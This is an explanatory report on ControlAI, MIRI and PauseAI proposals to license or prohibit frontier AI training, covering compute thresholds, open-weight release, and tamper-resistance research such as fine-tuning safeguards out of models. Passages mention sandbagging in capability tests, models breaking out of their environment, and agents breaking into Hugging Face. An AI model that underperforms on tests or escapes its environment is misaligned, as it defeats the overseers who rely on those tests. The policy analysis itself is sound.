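# Plans to license or prohibit frontier AI from ControlAI, MIRI and pause advocates, and how they treat open model weights

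## Training runs, model weights and the groups that want them restricted

Between 2024 and 2026, several advocacy groups published plans to license or ban the training of the most capable AI systems. Three of the groups are ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit active in Britain and the United States; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California; and PauseAI, a protest movement that started in the Netherlands. All three think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. By September 2026, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress had introduced or announced bills that resemble parts of these plans.

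### How developers make and run a model

A large language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The calculation contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During a training run, thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text, divided into tokens that average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the software compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a file of weights that determine what the model does, so anyone who copies the file has a copy of the model.

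A model fresh from this first large run continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. In fine-tuning, they show it examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and a scoring procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training adjusts the same weights and has usually taken much less computing than the first run. Efforts to improve models increasingly go into this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's edition of a large international scientific review. A rule that covers only the first run would miss post-training.

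Inference is running a trained model to get an answer. It does not change the weights, but it uses the same kinds of chips as training, so an inspector cannot tell just from seeing that a data centre is busy whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the file for anyone to download, and theirs are open-weight models. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, and can also post-train it into something the developer never offered, such as a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that lag holds, a capability that a regulator supervises at the frontier this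 year will be on ordinary download sites next year, unless the rules cover publication as well. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.)

### Measuring a training run

Regulators want a measure that they can apply before the model exists. Most of the plans use floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of the arithmetic steps in a training run. FLOP/s, with a stroke, is a rate: it describes how fast a chip or a data centre works. For a language model the usual estimate of the total is

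C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four. N counts active parameters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and a weight that sits idle adds no arithmetic.

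The European Commission (2025) gave training compute an annex of its own in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces some of the Commission's examples. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP,

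which is the figure in the example. Another model has only 1 billion parameters, but its training took 370,000 hours of work by H100 chips, the Nvidia processors that serve as the common unit for measuring clusters, and consumed 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly nine times the compute for a model about a quarter of the size. Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to how much training went into a model.

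The two examples also fall on opposite sides of a line in European law. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose AI, as Sayssa (2025) explains in *Training compute*. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies. Here the rule places duties on the provider but doesn't require anyone to get permission to train. Specialised models, such as those for weather forecasting or transcription, don't count as general-purpose AI even above the threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The same overview says that a model of about a billion parameters typically reaches 10²³ FLOP if its dataset is "substantial", which by the formula means roughly 17 trillion tokens.

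The Commission's second example implies that each H100 chip performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a thousand chips about 24 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a hundred thousand chips the same time. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the summary of the international report in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

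The formula has limits that often come up in arguments about the plans. It doesn't measure what the finished model can do. As researchers find better training methods, algorithmic efficiency (the capability gained from a given amount of FLOP) rises, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly, because much of the computing goes to generating the model's attempts, and a regulator has to decide whether those operations count.

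### Where a rule can apply

Chips are the earliest place to intervene. They are easier to track than software because frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and their supply chain has several bottlenecks. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which announces its draft treaty, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, a hundred thousand would cost roughly $3 billion, and a purchase of that size is hard to hide. Rules at this stage might require data centres to register, verify who their customers are or admit inspectors.

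Compute thresholds apply to the training run. A developer knows roughly how large the model and its training data will be before starting, so a regulator can ask for a declaration, demand an application or refuse the run. A threshold becomes less effective, though, if someone publishes a method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute. Some of the plans would therefore also restrict research on more efficient algorithms, or its publication. This is the most intrusive of the options, since it governs what people may study and write, and the groups proposing it present it with some care. MIRI hopes to keep the limits narrow, arguing that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

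A rule can also take effect at deployment, when the developer offers the model to users. This lets a regulator test the actual model instead of forecasting its capabilities from a FLOP count. But the weights already exist by then, so someone could steal them, or the company could use the model internally without releasing it. Publishing the weights is separate from deploying the model on the developer's own servers, and a rule about publication has to apply beforehand because nobody can recall the copies. The plans treat the spread of chips, weights and training methods to more holders as proliferation, a concept borrowed from nuclear arms control.

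### Licence, prohibition and pause

A licence is permission that a developer must get from a regulator before doing something such as training or releasing a model, and the regulator can withdraw it. A prohibition forbids the act and offers no ordinary way to get permission. A temporary pause is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a set condition is met.

How long a pause lasts depends on the condition for ending it. PauseAI (2024) would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, only if someone can guarantee their safety. It adds that the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what people want from it, may have no solution, and that if so, nobody should ever train such systems. Its pause could therefore be permanent. MIRI's halt would last until development can proceed safely, which MIRI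 thinks could take decades.

A licence requirement has the same effect on training as a ban if the regulator sets conditions that no applicant can meet. The legal default still differs, because a developer who meets a licence's conditions can go ahead, while a prohibition applies to every developer until a legislature or a group of treaty members changes the law.

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The pause would last until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Regulation after the pause would therefore presumably be much like licensing, while the ban on superintelligence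 would remain.

To check compliance with a cap on compute, an inspector only needs to estimate the compute, C. A ban on superintelligence is defined by capability, so the inspector must judge what a model can do, or will be able to do after some post-training, and nobody can predict that from a training plan with much confidence.

### The three groups

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI. The group made policy recommendations for the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and it now drafts bills, briefs lawmakers and produces videos for a mass audience. It wants countries to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home as a first step towards an international agreement. ControlAI's *About Us* describes human extinction as a risk if attempts to build superintelligence succeed. The group was blunter in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI policy. ControlAI's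 *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) says the outcome of a race to build AI that can do any intellectual task a human can is that "we will all be dead", and puts such AI potentially two to four years away. Miotti leaves open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence under better institutions, but he regards a globally enforced ban as the precondition for trying.

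MIRI is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that giving such a system human values was a separate problem, and the institute spent most of the next two decades working on it. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time. MIRI now calls human extinction the default outcome and wants to stop AI development altogether until someone solves the alignment problem.

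MIRI's policy proposals come from its Technical Governance Team, which Lisa Thiergart founded in February 2024, according to the institute. The proposals are narrower than MIRI's slogan. They would preserve today's AI applications and permit small training runs, but target anything that advances general capabilities.

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* lists chapters in ten countries, from Canada to Nigeria, and describes their common goal as a pause in frontier development until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. The second condition sets PauseAI somewhat apart, as it considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control, even if the technical problem can be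 solved. Its central fear is also extinction, which was Meindertsma's reason for starting the group.

The main documents, in order:

- **2023:** Miotti argues in *TIME* for international coordination against extinction risk. Barten and Meindertsma make the case for a pause in an op-ed of their own; Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.
- **May 2024:** Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, states the institute's objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.
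- **October 2024:** Miotti publishes *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's main policy plan, and co-writes *The Compendium*, a guide to the extinction argument, with Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. The current version of the PauseAI Proposal dates from 9 October.
- **March 2025:** ControlAI sends its letter to the White House.
- **May 2025:** Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out the MIRI team's research agenda, which favours building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and then using it.
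- **November 2025:** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, publish the team's draft treaty. A short summary follows in May 2026 and a conference version in July.
- **2026:** ControlAI publishes ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduces a ControlAI-drafted bill in Parliament, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported.

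The groups agree about the danger but differ on whether a regulator should be able to license any frontier training. In its 2025 letter, ControlAI proposed that a developer with an acceptable plan for managing the risks could get a licence to train above 10²⁵ FLOP, as long as the resulting system was not superintelligent and had none of several other forbidden capabilities. MIRI opposes licensing any frontier training and suggests a strict upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for the duration of its proposed halt. PauseAI uses the same threshold as ControlAI but would prohibit training above it by default, allowing it only with a guarantee of safety.

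A company planning a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a general-purpose model with tens of billions of parameters would need no training licence under ControlAI's letter. PauseAI would require an international agency to approve the run, and would include it in the pause if anyone expected the model to outperform GPT-4. MIRI's draft would forbid the run.

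## Why a released model cannot be recalled, and why that matters to a halt

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Training it took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A run of that size would need no licence under ControlAI's letter. If a regulator later decided that allowing such a run had been a mistake, it could fine the developer and close its data centre, but the weights would still be on other people's computers.

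Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why nobody can reverse a release. The 22 authors include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, and they are after better safeguards for such models, not a halt. Applied to a halt, their points give an argument with four premises:

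1. Copying weights costs almost nothing. At the chip speed implied by the European Commission's example, training gpt-oss-120b would take a single H100 about 2.8 million hours. At one byte per weight, the result is a file of roughly 120 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. People download the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can train the safeguards out, and can simply switch off any filters that came with the model.
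3. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, and can't take the copies back.
4. Later post-training can make a published model more capable than it was on the day of release. The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and built its reasoning model R1 on the same weights. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, V3 stands at 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 at 142. That is slightly more than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, yet Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about a fifth more compute in total. DeepSeek did this work itself, but anyone with enough chips and know-how could have started from the same file.

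If all four hold, a decision to publish a model is final, and it covers both the version the regulator tested and every version others later make from it.

### Tools that stop working after publication

Revoking a closed model's licence can take the model out of use because users reach it through the developer's servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI cannot withdraw in the same way. Under a licensing system like ControlAI's, revoking a licence after the weights are published could stop the developer from training a successor, but the published model would stay in use.

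Terms of use do little to control how people use a model they have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, mentions allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's terms explicitly prohibited.

Monitoring inference fails for a similar reason. A closed developer can verify who its customers are, look for misuse and block accounts. Nobody can do this for all the copies of an open model. Inspectors watching data centres could still catch heavy use of the largest open models for a while. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year or less. Kembery (2024), in the Cambridge dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing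 AI Proliferation*, argues that governing AI through compute assumes large, expensive clusters that inspectors can find. That assumption weakens as capable models become smaller and easier to adapt.

A compute threshold set too high is the hardest mistake to repair. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and gives its original version an index score of 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took a fifth of that compute and scores 146. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in ControlAI's letter would therefore have covered GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, a much more capable model. If a model missed this way is closed, the regulator can lower the threshold and order the developer to stop serving it. But if the weights are open, the lower threshold applies only to later models, because anyone who has the weights can keep them and train them further.

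Wrongly blocking publication is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. A regulator that blocks a model by mistake can allow it a year later, though whatever good the model would have done in the meantime is lost. This asymmetry is the main reason to decide before publication and to be more careful about publishing weights than about offering the same model through a server. It doesn't determine how careful to be, because even the thousands of small models that can do no serious harm cannot be recalled once published. The case for restriction therefore also depends on how dangerous the models are and whether any safeguards survive.

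### How long safeguards last

Casper and colleagues think people can undo the safeguards of any open model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive. Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly on a small batch of examples.

The reported durability of a defence against tampering depends heavily on who tests it. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred, according to a review by Casper and co-authors cited in *TamperBench* (2026). *TamperBench* introduces a set of standard tests for tamper resistance, and defences that developers add in post-training mostly failed them.

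The best result so far comes from leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some of the models on all the data. For others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a keyword search and, in one variant, a small classifier that rechecked flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, and the two-stage filtering used less than 1 per cent of the compute for training.

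The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with any earlier defence, and their scores in other subjects did not fall. Circuit breaking, a leading post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly lost its effect even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

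This evidence has several limitations. Each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train by the formula C ≈ 6ND, roughly 1/250 of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026. Each fine-tuning attack used two chips for about 17 hours, and a well-funded group could use far more computing power. The tests measured factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. None of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents to read.

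It is also unclear how far the method generalises. Casper and colleagues report that another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter out, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Models in actual use are less protected than these experimental ones. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. CAISI used only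 prompts and did not alter the model's built-in safeguards, so it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reported that when CAISI and its British counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, the model helped with exploits and offensive cyber operations without objection.

### How far open models lag behind

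Premise 3 would matter less if open models were many years behind closed ones, because regulators could then study each new capability in closed models long before it appeared in an open one.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have not been catching up on this measure.

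Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. On 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

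AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and because a stalled attempt doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, unlike a well-protected company. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Later evidence suggests that matching it is taking longer. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

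The true overall gap may be larger than four months. Open developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, then six months old, across several fields. On a private CAISI software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

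Even eight months is a short time to pass a law. A government that starts drafting a rule on publishing weights only after a closed model shows a dangerous ability will probably be too late. If a halt stopped frontier training but still allowed developers to publish weights, open developers below the threshold could keep improving their models. They might eventually give everyone the capabilities of the halted closed models, without the safeguards.

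### How much danger publication adds

Critics of restriction judge a model by the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that the best models of the time gave bad actors negligible advantages and that society has other defences, such as banks blocking transactions and suppliers of synthetic DNA controlling what they sell. Even O'Brien and colleagues grant a version of the point about added danger, that a person could use a search tool without the model to get any dangerous information the tool can supply.

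Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and judged that it was not substantially more dangerous than other models already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls the baseline in such comparisons a moving target. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than any already available, every model passes the test, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. The baseline can only rise, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. Comparing a new model with existing ones is sensible, but a regulator would need to use the models available on a fixed date as the baseline.

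The claim that the advantages are negligible has also become less credible, at least for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. The evidence is thinner in biology, because most of it concerns what information models have and how readily they answer.

Open models have clearly added to the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues note that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making it. But these models are small, so a halt on large training runs would not cover them.

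### Research, defence and concentrated power

Open weights also do a lot of good, including for safety. Researchers who have the weights can look inside a model and alter it, which they can't do through a chat window. DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, and part of AISI's own safety work needs access to weights. Losing this access should worry supporters of a halt in particular, because MIRI's proposed halt would last until development can proceed safely, and someone has to do the research that makes it safe. Researchers could keep using models that are already public, but these would gradually become less representative of the systems that matter. Supervised access to the weights of newer models would partly substitute for open release, though someone would have to decide who gets it.

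Defenders use open models as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Both may be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model within hours and most hospitals don't.

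The objection about power is harder to answer. If only a few companies may hold the most capable models, everyone else must rent them on terms those companies can change. Users of an open model can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to their work and rely on it remaining available. AI Frontiers calls the alternative "digital feudalism". It adds that licensing favours closed developers because they control their models and can show a regulator that they comply.

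The strength of this objection depends on the kind of plan. A prohibition that applied equally to closed companies would prevent them from building more powerful models in private, though they would keep the strong models they already have. Licensing could concentrate power further, because a developer that releases its weights may be unable to meet the conditions for a licence. PauseAI's answer is democratic control over frontier development, but that moves power from companies to governments or an international agency, which may not reassure people who fear concentrated power.

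A related complaint is that precaution keeps open models permanently behind the frontier. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it released the more capable GPT-5, and a commentary in AI Frontiers argues that companies have an unspoken agreement to open only models that are no longer the best. It would permit open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Özcan and colleagues reply that this evidence may come too late, since without systematic testing a model's dangers might be discovered only after somebody has misused it. Supporters of restriction also consider the delay useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses before everyone has similar tools.

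In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which warns that if other countries able to build such models don't impose similar limits, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. Two years later this is a practical problem, because the leading open models, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, all come from China. An American or British ban on publication would not cover them, which helps to explain why ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI all want an international agreement.

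### Tiered release

A middle position between free publication and a ban is for developers to open a model gradually as evidence of its safety accumulates. NTIA describes two ways to do this. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively more people and watches for harm at each stage. Under structured access, rules determine who may run the model, fine-tune it or build it into a product. One expert who commented to the agency proposed that developers start with secured access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period.

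Özcan and colleagues would make the conditions stricter as models become more capable. Only verified users might get the weights of the most advanced models, and only for approved purposes.

A developer can withdraw a model as long as people use it only on the developer's machines. Once verified users have the weights, a single leak has the same effect as publication. A staged release also reveals only what early users happen to try, and it can't show what the model will be able to do after outsiders have spent another year on post-training. Testers can narrow this gap by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they can only use the methods available at the time.

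So far, each developer decides for itself whether to release a model's weights. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The Centre for Future Generations wants government safety institutes to develop common risk thresholds and testing methods, and AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside evaluation and a documented decision before release, if necessary. If the evaluation is inconclusive, AI Frontiers would let the developer publish, while the Centre would hold the weights back until there is credible evidence that someone can control the risks.

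## ControlAI's phased plan of 2024, A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, would let a national regulator, rather than the developer, decide whether a highly capable model can be trained or released. Its premise is that building superintelligence could cause human extinction, and its measures are meant to solve that problem for at least 20 years. Many of its ideas first appeared in a 2023 draft treaty that was shorter and in some respects stricter.

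### The 2023 draft treaty

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. He was then at the AI company Conjecture, and he took some of the treaty's principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II sets a Danger Threshold and a higher Moratorium Threshold, which together make three tiers:

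| Training compute | What the treaty requires | A model in this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²¹ FLOP | No compute-based restriction, though countries may add their own | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens (6 × 10²⁰ FLOP) |
| Above 10²¹ FLOP (Danger Threshold) | Anyone developing or using the system must show that they follow suitable regulations and safeguards | The *Deep Ignorance* models (2.3 × 10²² FLOP) |
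| Above 10²⁴ FLOP (Moratorium Threshold) | Countries prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, civilian or military | gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |

The Danger Threshold is very low. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with a billion parameters reaches it after training on about 170 billion tokens. One H100 could do that training in 24 days at the chip speed implied by the European Commission's example, and the chip would cost about $31,000 at the price MIRI gives for 2025. For this tier, Miotti suggests safeguards including information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. These would be hard for a university group with a single machine to meet. They also apply to users, so a firm that downloaded a small open model and ran it in its own office would have to show compliance too.

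The Moratorium Threshold was well below the frontier in 2023. GPT-4, released that March, used about 21 times that much training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Article II makes no exception for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4 and not train a successor.

The important words in Article II for open weights are "transfer" and "possession". Publishing a file for anyone to download is presumably a transfer, and keeping the file is possession. If the treaty had been in force in August 2025, it would have forbidden OpenAI to publish gpt-oss-120b and everyone else to keep a copy. A ban on possession would probably remove a model from download sites and law-abiding companies. It would do much less about private copies on portable drives, because inspectors wouldn't know where to look.

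Besides capping compute, countries would have to prohibit human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, however little compute went into them. The treaty equates the first two, defining them as AI that performs at human level "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. These definitions are open to dispute. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, describes existing systems as human-level or better at some challenging cognitive tasks, so a court would have to decide how many such tasks make a wide variety.

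The treaty also defines FLOP too narrowly, counting only single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers. Developers of large models do most of their training arithmetic with shorter numbers because it is faster. Read literally, the definition would leave most of a large training run uncounted, so a final text would have to count operations at every precision.

To check compliance, countries would report where they have large concentrations of advanced chips and how many, and would negotiate a protocol for independent investigators. They would also set up a hotline between leaders, protect whistleblowers and rehearse emergency plans, including plans to stop a training run just before or after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold and to stop the spread of a dangerous model. The treaty's example of how to stop the spread is to withdraw access to the model's API, the interface through which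 other people's software uses a model on the developer's servers. That works for a closed model but not for one whose weights have been published.

The treaty also commits its members to negotiate the creation of an international agency that would study how to control very powerful AI and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium given compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. Article II does not exempt the agency from the cap, but *Taking control* includes an exemption for a highly secure Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body allowed to do research above the Moratorium Threshold. Regulators certified by MAGIC would review development between the two thresholds, and work below the Danger Threshold would be unaffected. MAGIC would also update the thresholds as training methods improved. Countries would have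 good reason to argue about who runs MAGIC, because it would set limits for everyone else that did not apply to itself.

### Three phases

*A Narrow Path* puts national law first and builds the international system around it. Phase 0, "Safety", is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years through prohibitions, licences, independent national regulators and an international treaty. Phase 1 is meant to keep this arrangement stable between countries, including when a government is tempted to break away. It would set up GUARD, a joint international project on AI alignment. Phase 2 aims for transformative AI that people can control.

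The 20 years are a minimum, so the plan's restrictions could continue afterwards. ControlAI wants the time for work that it thinks nobody can yet do. According to the plan's summary, people cannot predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before they develop it, and have very limited ways to measure its competence afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview about the plan, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, covers what a mature science of intelligence would look like. Such a science would let a developer calculate from a model's design what it will be able to do, roughly as an engineer calculates the load on a bridge.

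GUARD resembles MAGIC, and early readers compared the idea to a Manhattan Project with competitors banned. One of them suggested letting GUARD sell shares in itself and subscriptions to its models, to give industry more reason to accept the plan. That might work, but it would also give GUARD's investors a reason to press for early release, the kind of pressure the plan is supposed to remove.

A Narrow Path supports some of its claims about urgency poorly. A reader who checked the factual claims in its introduction found that the evidence for AI rivalling humanity was a March 2023 magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, and that the claim that superintelligence could cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars had no source. This reader thought both claims could well be true. Another reader objected to the statement that companies consider superintelligence a matter of "when",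 since the sources cited describe it as possible or expected. These gaps matter less to the design of the rules than to whether a legislator would accept rules this strict, because the plan assumes the risk of extinction and doesn't try to prove it.

### What nobody may build

Phase 0 has four safety conditions:

1. No AI system may improve other AI systems.
2. No AI system may be capable of breaking out of its environment.
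3. No AI system may be unbounded, meaning that its developer cannot say in advance what it will and won't be able to do.
4. The general intelligence of AI systems must stay below the level at which they would be superhuman at general tasks.

The first condition is the most disputed. AI that improves AI could set off a rapid series of improvements, each made by a more capable system than the last, before a regulator could react. But ordinary software also helps people build AI, so ControlAI limits the rule to "found systems", meaning systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A spreadsheet or a hand-written program for scheduling chips would remain legal. ControlAI says the rule leaves most software untouched and affects only a very small subset of AI activities.

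One reader pointed out in reply that the definition still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, because training finds a model's weights by optimisation. This doesn't make ChatGPT illegal, because the rule concerns what a found system does. People could still use a chatbot to draft letters. The rule would most affect AI developers, who use language models to write code, produce training examples and grade the answers of newer models. They would lose those tools, or at least face a long argument about which uses count as improvement.

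An early critic would drop the first condition and keep most of the rest. He thinks it addresses few dangers that the others miss, and that it would be either too unpopular to enact or, if watered down, too weak to help. He seems right that it would be unpopular, but his claim that it is redundant is less convincing. AI systems might find training methods efficient enough to undercut a compute threshold, and only the first of the four conditions is aimed at that work.

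The second condition concerns capability, so a model could breach it without trying to escape. A regulator would need to test whether the model could, for example, break the security of the computer it runs on and copy its own weights elsewhere. Passing such a test wouldn't prove the model safe. One reviewer of work on the plan raised the problem of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it can.

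To enforce the third condition, the plan requires a safety justification before deployment, in which the developer must make a valid case that the system is predictable and will stay within stated limits. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a regulator that is unsure should refuse approval. A company with a narrow system, such as one that only predicts the shapes of proteins, could probably meet this standard because the system has few kinds of output. Meeting it would be much harder for a general-purpose model. If ControlAI is right that nobody can predict or properly measure the capabilities of advanced AI, an honest developer of a frontier model couldn't write a valid justification today, and the licensing system would work as a ban until the science improved.

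### From application to shutdown

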